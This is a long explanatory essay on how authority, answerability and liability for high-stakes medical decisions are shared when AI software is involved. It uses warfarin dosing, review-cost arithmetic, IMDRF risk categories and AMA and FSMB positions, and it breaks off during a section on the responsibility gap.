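# Who should own high-stakes medical decisions made with AI support, and when it is appropriate to rely on an AI system

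## What it means to own a medical decision

In medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) software drafts letters, summarises research, reads scans, calculates drug doses and, in a few places, renews prescriptions. Some systems do a single task, such as finding nodules on a chest scan. Others are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which doctors and patients consult about symptoms and treatments. A licensed professional has long had both the authority to make a medical decision and the responsibility for it. AI complicates this arrangement, especially for high-stakes decisions, meaning those in which an error can cause death or serious or irreversible harm. Doctors, patients, hospitals, software companies and regulators each have a part in such decisions, and they disagree about how much anyone may leave to AI.

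### A change of dose, step by step

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is a useful example because adjusting the dose is routine and a mistake can kill. Doctors prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause bleeding. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists adjust the dose using a blood test called the international normalized ratio (INR). The INR is about 1 in a person who takes no such drug, and it rises as the blood takes longer to clot. The usual target in atrial fibrillation is 2.0 to 3.0. Most bleeds associated with warfarin have serious outcomes, and up to 10% were fatal in earlier studies cited in *Warfarin Quality Metrics for Hospitalized Older Adults*. *Profile and outcome of patients with Warfarin Toxicity* cites an American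 review of 42,585 cases of drug harm in which drugs of this class accounted for 17.6% of emergency visits, more than any other class.

Doctors working alone often miss the target range for warfarin, so researchers have built dosing software. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* describes a model developed on 22,502 patients from three drug trials and tested against the records of 5,730 patients from a fourth. *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact*, a study of 127 past patients, estimated that they would have spent about as much time in range under the software as they did under their physicians. In *AI-WAR*, a study of 400 patients at two Chinese hospitals, patients who used the software spent more time in range than those under standard care. But the patients chose their own group, and the more diligent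 ones may have preferred the software.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and her INR comes back at 1.7. Raising her dose now would be a mistake because she missed two tablets last week, which could explain the low reading, and yesterday she started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect.

Whether anyone notices depends first on the data. *The quality of pharmacist-led community warfarin management across 2 provinces in Canada* describes a service in which staff ask at every test whether the patient has missed a dose, started a new medicine, been in hospital, or had any bleeding or bruising. They enter the answers and the INR into a program. If a nurse skips the questions, or the woman does not think of a week's antibiotic as a new medicine, the record is wrong before the program calculates anything, and only those two people are in a position to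 correct it.

The software then calculates a dose and a date for the next test. With an INR of 1.7 and no antibiotic on record, it might raise the dose by 10%, which would be defensible if the record were complete. The developer and the clinic could have stopped the error at this step through limits set months earlier. The developer can program limits beyond which the software gives no dose and hands the case to a human (called escalation), and the clinic can decide how tight those limits should be. But an INR of 1.7 is unremarkable, and a limit set for extreme readings would not catch it.

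Next, the clinician sees the proposed dose and can override it. She may open the chart and find the antibiotic, or, with forty such proposals waiting, she may accept the dose without checking. The patient can ask why the dose is going up and can refuse it. Only the patient knows for certain which tablets she took. A pharmacist filling a new prescription can check it against the antibiotic if both came through the same pharmacy. But many patients keep warfarin tablets of several strengths at home, so a clinic can change the dose by telephone without a pharmacist seeing the change.

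After that, the remaining safeguard is the next INR test. The same software chose the test date from the same incomplete record, so one missing fact can both lead to the wrong dose and delay the test that could reveal the error.

### Authority, answerability and liability

Owning a medical decision has three parts. Authority is the power to make it. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain it and to face sanctions for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate a person harmed by it. A doctor in solo practice who examines a patient, sets the dose and later defends it in court comes close to holding all three, although her insurer pays most of what a court awards.

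With warfarin, the parts of owning a decision were separated well before AI arrived. The Canadian pharmacists had delegated authority to adjust doses and could override the software, so a decision that once belonged to the physician had moved to another licensed professional. An American trial, *Warfarin Patient Self-Management in the US Health Care System*, went further by having patients set their own doses, with an online tool or from experience alone. They were told to contact a clinician in high-risk situations, such as an INR below 1.5 or above 5.0, symptoms of bleeding or a clot, or an upcoming invasive procedure. An INR of 1.7 would not by itself have required a call. If a patient in such a scheme chooses badly, she has exercised the authority and bears the harm, and she may have nobody to claim against unless the clinic selected or taught her carelessly.

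If the clinic then connects the software directly to the patient's phone, she receives each new dosing instruction without anyone approving it. In practice, the developer who wrote the dosing rule and the clinic that switched it on hold the authority, though neither has examined her. The medical director may have to explain the dose to a regulator without being able to reconstruct how the model arrived at it, while the clinic's insurer or the manufacturer pays any compensation.

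The opposite mismatch is more common now. Legal and professional standards still hold the physician responsible even when AI has shaped the decision, according to *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), an evidence review by the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) for a meeting of physicians, regulators and AI companies. One of the cases written for that meeting, in DiMe's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026), concerns a primary care doctor with 2,400 patients. An AI system sorts her messages, drafts replies and selects patients for follow-up, and she signs off on its recommendations without having personally assessed most of the patients they concern. The organisers asked whether this was "delegation or abdication". She formally holds authority, answerability and liability, but she has little chance to exercise the authority.

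Authority, answerability and liability serve different purposes. Someone with authority they can really use can stop a wrong dose before the patient swallows it. Answerability gives someone a reason to find out why the dose was wrong, and liability provides compensation for the injury. Holding a doctor liable for AI proposals she has no time to check will secure compensation but prevent few injuries. Doctors are uneasy about their own liability. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% of respondents put them first.

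### What a medical licence adds

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors after medical school, national examinations and a period of supervised training, so a licence is evidence that others have tested the doctor's competence. A doctor who takes on a patient also acquires a legal duty to treat that patient with reasonable care and not to abandon them midway. A state medical board can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence, and it can act on dangerous conduct even if no injured patient sues. Separately from the licence, some states and most hospitals require doctors to carry insurance so that an injured patient has a realistic chance of being paid.

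A medical licence does not guarantee a correct warfarin dose. The doctor may have taken her exams thirty years ago, and licensing boards mostly act after something has gone wrong. DiMe also judges that state licensing rules have not kept pace with AI, and that continuing education requirements do not yet match the skills needed to work with it. The licence more reliably ensures that a named person is answerable for the decision and could lose her livelihood over it.

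Software goes through a different kind of scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for drugs and medical devices, authorises some AI products but does not regulate the practice of medicine. DiMe observed that the FDA still evaluates products at the moment of authorisation and for defined conditions of use, although it has begun to set expectations for monitoring products on the market. A company could submit its dosing model to examinations and insure it, but it would be harder to reproduce a clinician's duty to a particular patient, which the clinician could lose their profession for breaching.

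### How much the human does

Decision support software informs a clinician or recommends an action, and the clinician decides. Autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a clinician first approving it for that case. Clinics can choose among several levels of human oversight, from treating the AI's output as only a suggestion to letting it take effect without routine checks.

| Arrangement | What happens to the warfarin dose | When a clinician can stop an error |
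|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The software displays a suggestion; the clinician weighs it and writes her own order | Before the patient takes the dose |
| Review before action | The software prepares the complete order; the clinician approves or rejects it | Before the patient takes the dose |
| Review afterwards | The new dose goes straight to the patient; a clinician looks at every case, say within a day | After the first tablets, though often before harm, since warfarin acts over days |
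| Spot checks | The new dose goes straight to the patient; a clinician looks at a sample of cases | Only if this case falls in the sample |
| No routine review | The new dose goes straight to the patient; clinicians see only escalated cases | On escalation, or after a complaint or an injury |

Taken strictly, the definition of autonomous AI covers every arrangement in which the dose goes straight to the patient, even if someone carefully reviews it the next morning. Whether later review is good enough depends on how quickly a wrong dose can cause harm. Reviewing a day later is acceptable for many warfarin changes but would be too late for a drug that a nurse injects into a vein.

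Spot checks help monitor the system but offer little protection to any one patient. Suppose software changes 10,000 doses a month, ten of them dangerously, and a clinician checks a random 5%. In about 60% of months (0.95^10), her sample would include none of the ten dangerous changes.

People in the field often say a system has a "human in the loop" if a clinician is involved at any point. DiMe pointed out that the phrase describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. For that, the clinician also needs the time, information and authority to question the output, which many current deployments do not consistently provide.

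### The standard of care and informed consent

When a patient sues a doctor for malpractice, the court compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. A bad outcome alone does not show that the doctor fell below that standard, since a patient can bleed on a well-chosen dose. A clinician who raised the 74-year-old's dose without asking about new medicines would probably have fallen below it, because the question is routine, but one who asked and received a wrong answer probably would not have. It is less clear whether a clinician who relied on a program's summary of the record would have met the standard, because competent clinicians have not yet agreed on how far to trust such summaries.

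The standard of care follows what competent clinicians do, so it can change as they adopt new tools. In another case written for the DiMe meeting, a radiologist reads 80 chest scans in a shift, and an AI tool flags probable lung nodules on three of them. She agrees with two and overrides the third, and a different hospital later finds early cancer in that patient. On published benchmarks, the tool has higher sensitivity than she does, meaning it detects a larger share of real nodules. This counts against her less than it seems to, because a tool can reach high sensitivity by also flagging many harmless shadows. A radiologist who never overrode such a tool would send healthy people for biopsies. Still, a doctor in her position could face a claim for ignoring a correct alert or for following a wrong one, and DiMe noted that failing to use a validated AI tool could itself become a standard-of-care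 question. Who pays is a separate matter, decided by malpractice and product liability rules.

Informed consent protects the patient's share of the authority. Before treatment, the clinician must explain the proposed treatment, its material risks and the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. A patient who is capable of deciding may then agree or refuse. For warfarin, that means discussing strokes, bleeding, regular tests and the other drugs available. Consent to those risks does not excuse a careless dose. American states differ on how much a doctor has to disclose. Some require what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require what a reasonable physician would tell the patient. Under either test, it is unclear whether the doctor must mention that software calculated the dose. The case for telling the patient is strongest where no clinician will check the dose first,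 since most patients would assume that one had. Physicians show little interest in new rules on this, and requirements on patient consent and on disclosing AI use came last of the seven regulatory actions in the AMA survey.

### How many doctors and patients use AI

In a survey the AMA ran in January and February 2026, 72% of American physicians said they used at least one AI application, nearly double the comparable figure of 38% for 2023. Another 9% were uncertain which applications their practice offered, and the AMA added the two groups together as "any awareness or use". Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the combined 81% as the share who "use AI in their practices", and that figure has been widely repeated.

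Most of that use does not directly involve decisions such as setting a warfarin dose. The most common use is summarising research and standards of care, reported by 39% of physicians, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, at 30%. Only 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are based on doctors' own reports, and doctors may not recognise that a program built into the hospital's record system uses AI.

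The public also uses AI for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

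Many of these people still see a clinician afterwards. In an earlier KFF poll (2026), 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider. But 19% of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the AI's answers. Patients may not tell their doctors about any of this. In the AMA survey, three in ten physicians believed that most of their patients use AI, while 8% said that most of their patients tell them so.

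### Four positions

Some people would use AI freely where mistakes would do little harm or could easily be caught in time, and leave high-stakes decisions to a licensed human. The AMA wants a physician behind every clinical decision, and JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that under the association's 2026 policy, AI in patient care should operate under physician oversight. Others would give an AI system its own authority once it has been shown to perform a defined task well, an approach Utah is trying in its pilots. Still others hold that an adult may rely on AI directly for decisions about her own body, whether or not a doctor is involved.

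## The case for sorting decisions by stakes and checkability

Medicine already sorts decisions by how much harm a mistake could do. Anyone can buy ibuprofen in a supermarket, and nurses give routine vaccines under a standing order, but only a licensed prescriber can start a patient on warfarin. People who would sort AI's work the same way argue that clinicians have little time to check anything. A doctor reviewing forty proposed warfarin doses is more likely to notice that a patient is also taking an antibiotic that interacts with the drug if she has not spent the previous hour approving appointment reminders. Leaving low-stakes or easily checked tasks to AI would free her attention for the decisions that a licensed human must answer for.

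The case rests on how much mistakes differ in the harm they can do. KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026) observes that a spreadsheet may record both a formatting slip and a dangerous dose for a child as errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, holds in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that risk to patients generally rises as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine. It says boards should hold doctors more strictly to account as that risk rises. According to two lawyers' summary on JD Supra, the guidance puts administrative tasks at the low end of risk and clinical decision support at the high end, with chatbots and talk therapy slightly below it. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea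 for doctors*, the Indian physician Rajiva Gupta argues for "graded autonomy", in which hospitals automate low-risk administration first and add clinical tasks only after testing them on Indian patients.

These schemes rank tasks mainly by stakes. Checkability deserves equal weight, because a pharmacist can catch some potentially fatal errors in a minute, while a milder error may go unnoticed for years.

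### Two ways to check

An output is checkable if someone can find its errors with less effort than doing the task from scratch, either before acting on it or soon enough afterwards to undo the harm. Checking before acting and finding errors afterwards are quite different activities.

One option is to verify an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. If the system reports that two drugs are safe together, a pharmacist can look the pair up in a standard reference. Verification is worthwhile when confirming an answer takes much less work than producing it, as Ahuja (2026) concluded in *The Checking Problem* after testing AI models on six kinds of document work from finance. In those cases, the tool saves effort even if someone reviews every output. It isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

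The design of a tool affects how much checking it needs. In Ahuja's tests, a plain tool gave the reviewer no reason to trust one item more than another, so she had to check all of them. When the tool had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item, she could skip about half and still keep the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. But on summaries of long documents, the stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. If medical summaries behave the same way, a doctor could not rely on the tool's confidence to choose which lines to check. Omissions are even harder to catch, because citations only link what a summary includes to its source and can't lead a doctor to an allergy that the software left out.

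The other way to check a decision is to take a reversible step and watch the result. A clinic that raises a warfarin dose can repeat the INR a few days later and lower the dose if needed. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes in a similar way. According to Gupta, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

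Having a human monitor an AI system without approving each case works only if a warning sign appears before the harm does and someone is looking for it then. Adjusting a warfarin dose usually meets that condition, but stopping warfarin does not, because the INR falls to about 1 whether or not stopping was wise, and the first evidence of a mistake may be a stroke. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves this kind of supervision for low-risk systems, but reversibility seems a better test than risk. Insulin is a dangerous drug, yet a patient can adjust tomorrow's dose based on today's blood sugar.

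### Sorting real tasks

Putting stakes and checkability together gives four groups of tasks, each with a different arrangement.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Writing questions for an appointment; summarising a visit for the clinician who was in the room. AI does the task freely. | Guessing which food caused one mild stomach upset. AI does the task freely, and the user treats the answer as a guess. |
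| **High stakes** | Looking up whether two drugs interact. AI answers, and someone confirms it against a reference before acting. | Reading a scan; deciding whether to stop a blood thinner. A licensed human decides, with AI as an adviser. |

Some results from scan-reading software are easier to check than others. If the software marks a nodule, the radiologist can look at that spot and judge it quickly. If it marks nothing, she can confirm that the scan is clear only by reading all of it, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

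The visit summary is low-stakes only for a short time. On the day of the visit, the clinician remembers the conversation and can correct the text in a minute or two. Six months later, a doctor who has never met the patient may use the summary to choose an antibiotic. If it omits a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned, nobody may remember the allergy by then. The FSMB warns that AI-written records without proper oversight can harm patients, and it holds physicians responsible for reviewing them. A defender of sorting can accept this duty, since a quick review on the day of the visit can prevent a serious error later.

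Each decision needs its own label, high-stakes or low-stakes, because one disease can involve both kinds. A poor choice of acne cream usually causes some irritation and wastes a month. But isotretinoin, an acne pill, can cause severe birth defects, so prescribing it to someone who may be pregnant is a high-stakes decision.

### When review is worth its cost

The table gives no threshold for when a human should review AI output, but we can calculate one with simple arithmetic. Let e be the AI's error rate and L the average loss from an error, in money. Without review, the expected loss per case is e·L.

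Now add a reviewer who catches a share d of the errors. The errors she misses still cost e·(1−d)·L. Her time costs c. She also has some chance, f, of changing a correct output into a wrong one, which adds (1−e)·f·L. Review pays when all of this comes to less than the loss without it:

e·(1−d)·L + (1−e)·f·L + c < e·L

Subtracting e·(1−d)·L from both sides leaves

e·d·L > c + (1−e)·f·L

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the reviewer's time plus the harm she introduces. The formula assumes that an output she spoils does as much harm as an AI error, and that she corrects every error she catches.

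Researchers in other fields have built fuller versions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) weighs the cost and capacity of human review against the remaining risk, and proposes counting separately the cases where a reviewer changes a correct output. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong, so catching errors is worth less when the worker is bad at the task. Both papers are theoretical and do not measure the real values of d and f.

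The numbers below are invented. Each review costs $40, and the reviewer introduces errors into 0.5% of correct outputs. The loss from a wrong warfarin dose is set at $100,000. Most wrong doses do no lasting harm, but the loss would average that much if one in a hundred caused harm valued at $10 million.

| Decision | e | d | L | Harm prevented | Cost of review, including spoiled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
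| Acne cream | 5% | 60% | $100 | $3 | about $40 |
| Warfarin dose, careful reviewer | 2% | 60% | $100,000 | $1,200 | about $530 |
| Warfarin dose, hurried reviewer | 2% | 20% | $100,000 | $400 | about $530 |

Reviewing the acne cream wastes nearly all of the $40. With the same error rate and reviewer, review would be worth its cost only if the average error cost at least about $1,600. For warfarin, review does more good than harm only if the reviewer catches at least 26.5% of the errors, and the hurried reviewer catches fewer than that.

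Higher stakes would not make the hurried reviewer's check worthwhile. Of the $530, $490 comes from correct doses that she changes for the worse, and that amount grows in proportion to L. Even if L were a billion dollars, she would have to catch about a quarter of the errors for her review to do more good than harm. Having a human review dangerous decisions therefore makes sense only if the human is good enough at it. How often clinicians catch AI errors in practice has to be measured.

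Better software weakens the case for review further. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, even the careful reviewer would prevent only $300 of harm at a cost of about $540. She might also become less careful, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in an analysis of human review capacity. There is also some evidence that reviewers spoil correct outputs. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to check its work significantly lowered performance.

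A clinic could improve these numbers by requiring clinicians to phone the patient or ask a colleague before overriding a dose. If that cut f to 0.1%, the cost of review would drop to about $140, not counting the extra calls, and even the hurried reviewer would be worth having.

Cutting the reviewer's time is harder. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) describes physicians who spend considerable time verifying AI text, even when it is good, because they remain accountable for it. A partial check may be a reasonable compromise. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked up lines in company financial statements to check AI drafts containing deliberate errors. It caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The samples were small and no human took part, but the result fits the ordinary experience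 that a quick look in the most likely place finds a good share of mistakes. For warfarin, a partial check might cover little more than the list of recent medicines.

### Why someone should answer for the decision anyway

In the arithmetic, L is the loss to everyone, but a reviewer may mostly consider her own. Huang and colleagues show that a rational worker can stop checking AI output because the effort outweighs the harm a missed error would do her, even though her employer would prefer her to check. In their model, a small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all. A doctor who faces no consequences for approving a bad dose is in a similar position. The threat of losing her licence would bring her interests closer to the patient's, so being answerable may be what makes her review carefully.

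If nothing makes the hurried reviewer more accurate, requiring her approval costs about $130 per dose on the invented numbers, with $90 in extra harm to patients and $40 for her time. There may still be good reasons to want a person who answers for the dose. The FSMB says a doctor who simply carries out an AI recommendation without a rationale of her own may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A decision can turn out well even if no one had good grounds for it, and a patient who agrees to a treatment is entitled to hear the reasons for it.

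Some decisions also have no correct answer apart from what the patient wants. Two people with the same risks of stroke and bleeding can reasonably disagree about stopping a blood thinner. One may have nursed a parent after a stroke and accept a lot of bleeding to avoid having one. An AI system could ask about this, perhaps more patiently than a busy doctor. But if it ignored the reply, the patient would have no one to hold to account unless a person or institution had accepted responsibility.

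None of this shows that the person who answers for the decisions must approve every case. A clinic could name a physician who chooses the dosing software, sets its limits, investigates its failures and meets patients who want an explanation. She would answer for thousands of doses she never saw, and patients would avoid the extra harm that a hurried reviewer causes. But she might be able to explain only why she trusted the software in general, and the FSMB expects more. It wants the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its recommendation and why following it was acceptable, even when nobody can trace the model's reasoning step by step.

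A general explanation may be enough for routine dose changes. But if the decision is whether to stop the drug altogether, a defender of sorting would want a clinician to talk to the patient and decide, even if the software's record were slightly better than the clinician's. People who care only about outcomes will find this hard to accept, and the gap in accuracy could grow large enough to change who should decide.

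### The regulators' version

Device regulators have sorted medical software by stakes for more than a decade. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device*, which places software in one of four categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest).

| State of the patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
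|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The columns describe how much depends on the software's output. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" management if its output triggers no immediate or near-term action. The rows describe the patient's situation. For example, a condition is critical if the patient needs prompt, accurate treatment to avoid death or lasting disability.

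The IMDRF puts software that distinguishes a blocked artery from a bleed in a stroke patient in category IV, because doctors treat the two in opposite ways and have little time. A system for planning radiotherapy is in category III, software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in II, and software that stores old blood pressure readings is in I. A calculator that helps diabetic patients choose a mealtime insulin dose is in category II because, according to the IMDRF, the treatment is not normally time-critical. That is debatable, since too much fast-acting insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours.

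Checkability plays only a minor part in the scheme. The IMDRF lists users' ability to detect erroneous output as a factor in safety, but does not make it a separate axis. Instead, it accounts for checkability through the time available, since its definitions of serious and non-serious conditions rest on the assumption that a user who is not rushed can notice a bad recommendation. The scheme is also stricter when lay users have no professional support, in which case a serious condition is treated as critical. By that logic, warfarin software might be in category II when it advises a clinician, and III or IV when it sends doses directly to a patient at home.

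The categories are not legally binding, and the forum presented them as a shared vocabulary. Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, a guide from a software vendor, describes them as rarely used on their own, although European guidance maps them onto the EU's legal risk classes. American law uses a test closer to checkability. Whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Other groups continue to develop similar tiered systems. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes three tiers for AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems, and requires human verification in the middle tier, where the grades may indirectly affect care.

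The IMDRF added much of the missing detail in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the older scheme. The document describes four degrees of autonomy, from software that only advises to software that acts alone. It suggests asking whether the user has time to review the output, whether an error could cause irreversible harm, and whether the harm might appear long afterwards. It also acknowledges that completely rigid risk categories may not always be possible or useful.

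Regulators lean heavily towards stakes. For example, the IMDRF says it can help to set the probability of failure to 1 and concentrate on the consequences, because experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. In the review formula, that means treating e as 100%. This is sensible caution for a new product, but it doesn't help a clinic decide whether a tool with five years of good results still needs a human to approve each case.

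### Small errors across millions of users

Critics object that even small errors become expensive once enough people use the same system. With the same invented numbers as before, an AI that recommended acne creams ten million times a year would make mistakes costing $50 million, more than a single dermatologist's bad advice about creams ever could.

The total is a good reason to worry about the software, but not to have a human review each recommendation. Review costs grow with the number of users just as the benefits do, so reviewing all ten million would cost about $405 million and prevent $30 million of harm. By contrast, the developer pays for a software improvement once, and every user benefits. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% would save $10 million a year, which would pay for a good deal of testing. So anyone who wants to leave low-stakes tasks to AI should also want someone to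 measure the errors across all users. A doctor who sees six of the bad recommendations will probably attribute them to chance, and only the developer or a large health system has enough cases to notice a pattern.

Lower error rates also do not guarantee less harm. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves. Harmful approvals rise by half even though each decision is safer. Free medical advice could have the same effect if it leads people to ask far more questions. Whether that is bad overall depends on what they would have done otherwise, since some of them would have had no advice.

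### Stakes that appear only afterwards

The harder objection is that people often learn what was at stake only after the decision. A man with a new headache asks a chatbot to help him write questions for an appointment in two weeks, which is the least risky task in the table. If the headache comes from a bleed in his brain, the important decision was one nobody noticed him making, whether to wait two weeks.

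Doctors have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by considering the possible causes of a headache before they know the actual one. Sorting can work the same way, because L is an average over all the cases that look alike at the time. Suppose that one wrong answer in 2,000 about new headaches leads to harm valued at $5 million. The average loss is then at least $2,500, even if the other 1,999 wrong answers do no harm. That is above the $1,600 at which review became worthwhile in the earlier example. With those numbers, the chatbot should send questions about new headaches to a clinician, or at least ask about warning signs such as sudden onset before helping with the list.

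It also helps to choose the higher category when the stakes are unclear. The IMDRF classifies software that covers several conditions by the most dangerous one. A clinic could treat any request from a pregnant woman, a small child or someone on a blood thinner as high-stakes until a clinician decides otherwise. But every case moved up takes some of the reviewer's time, and if a clinic moves everything up, the doctor again has forty proposals and no time to read them.

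Some cases that look harmless on all the available information will still turn out badly. A clinic can begin to measure how often this happens by having a clinician review a random sample of the cases sorted as low-stakes. The people most at risk are those the software passes over. The IMDRF's 2025 document describes a program that searches medical records for prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients who score above a threshold. It rates the risk as fairly low because the condition develops slowly and clinicians have time to review the cases they see. But clinicians aren't alerted to patients below the threshold, so a patient wrongly scored as healthy may not learn of the mistake until another test finds the disease.

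## The case for a physician behind every clinical decision

Sorting decisions by seriousness works only if somebody recognises the serious ones in time. Many physicians doubt that clinics can do this reliably with rules, so they want a physician behind every clinical decision, including those that look routine. They accept AI that drafts, calculates or recommends, as long as a doctor directs its use and is responsible for what happens to the patient.

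### What the profession asks for

State medical boards have no power over software, so the FSMB's 2024 guidance holds the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Under the guidance, the doctor should know how the developer designed the tool and what data it was trained on, check it for bias before using it, and get the patient's consent. She may not simply ignore the tool's result. If she rejects its recommendation, she should write down why, and her reason should generally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care.

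The AMA took a similar position on 9 June 2026. Its House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, told its leaders to lobby for laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to a MedPage Today report reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). In its own announcement, the AMA described AI as an assistive tool and rejected it as an autonomous decision-maker. Neither the AMA's resolution nor the FSMB's guidance has the force of law, and each state board can decide how much of the guidance to follow.

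Existing AMA policy calls for a "qualified human" who can override the AI, "with few exceptions". Tyroch (2026) reprints the policy in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a draft resolution for the June meeting. Under the policy, a qualified human is a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI, and that physician should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater.

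It makes sense to require someone who could do the work unaided, since anyone else has little basis for disagreeing with the software. Requiring a physician is harder to defend, because it would exclude the Canadian pharmacists who adjust warfarin doses and may know the drug better than many doctors do. The requirement also protects physicians' position against other professions, which is a reason to examine the arguments for it closely.

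The American Academy of Family Physicians was less sure, and LaTasha Seliby Perkins told the June meeting on its behalf that it wanted more study before the AMA passed a resolution. The academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output, a position close to sorting decisions by how easily the AI's answer can be checked.

### Renewals that hide a reassessment

Seliby Perkins also objected to AI renewing prescriptions. Refills for conditions such as diabetes and depression, or for anticoagulants such as warfarin, "are not merely administrative transactions", she said. Suppose the 74-year-old's warfarin prescription is due for renewal. Software can confirm that the drug and dose match the record and that her last INR was in range. A careful doctor would also ask whether she should still be taking warfarin. She may have fallen twice since the spring, or started taking ibuprofen for her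 knee, which raises the risk of bleeding. A newer anticoagulant that needs no INR tests might suit her better.

For some patients, a prescription renewal is the only regular time anyone reconsiders the drug. If software renews it each time, the patient may spend years on a treatment that a doctor chose for her when she was healthier. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that in April most members of Utah's medical licensing board made a similar objection to the state's AI renewal pilot.

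A doctor with forty renewals waiting may skip this reassessment and approve them all without opening a chart. Software can also ask about falls and new medicines, as the Canadian pharmacy staff do at every INR test. The argument is therefore stronger against a system that only matches records than against one that interviews the patient.

Defenders reply that a list of questions covers only what its author thought of. In a column for the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare consultancy, a clinician recalled moments in intensive care of instinctively sensing a problem that the data did not show: "AI saw stable data. I saw the patient." Such moments surely happen, but clinicians are more likely to remember the times their worry proved right than the times the patient turned out to be fine.

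In another story from the June meeting, which Mississippi physician Avani Patel heard from a fellow delegate, an AI program misread a haemoglobin level of 11.2 as an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and the usual threshold for diabetes is 6.5%, so 11.2% would mean severe disease. A haemoglobin of 11.2 grams per decilitre suggests, at most, mild anaemia. Anyone who looked at the original report could have caught the mistake in seconds. But a defender of sorting would also require someone to check a new diagnosis of diabetes, so the story is weak evidence that a physician must stand behind every kind of decision.

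### Deciding with the patient

The AMA's August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, gives physicians the job of balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Patients often have not worked out those preferences when they arrive. An 80-year-old with failing kidneys may ask her doctor to do everything possible. When the doctor explains that dialysis usually means three long sessions a week, the patient may realise that she most wants to be well enough to travel to a grandson's wedding in June.

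A chatbot could also discuss treatment options with a patient, but one reason to have a physician do it is that she can be made to defend what she said if she steers the patient carelessly. This matters because whoever describes the options also influences the choice. "Most people your age manage well on dialysis" and "many people your age give it up within a year" could both be accurate, but they would lead many patients in opposite directions.

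Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, worried that AI would spread first in underserved communities, so that vulnerable patients "get algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". Her concern is serious if AI displaces doctors whom those patients could otherwise have seen, but less so where the alternative was a four-month wait.

### Reasons, sanctions and the responsibility gap

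Supporters of this position also argue that accuracy is the wrong test. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on the ethics of autonomous medical AI, argues that the test should be whether a system can be held accountable like a physician, whatever its exam results. It proposes "redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that would stay under human authority however capable AI became.

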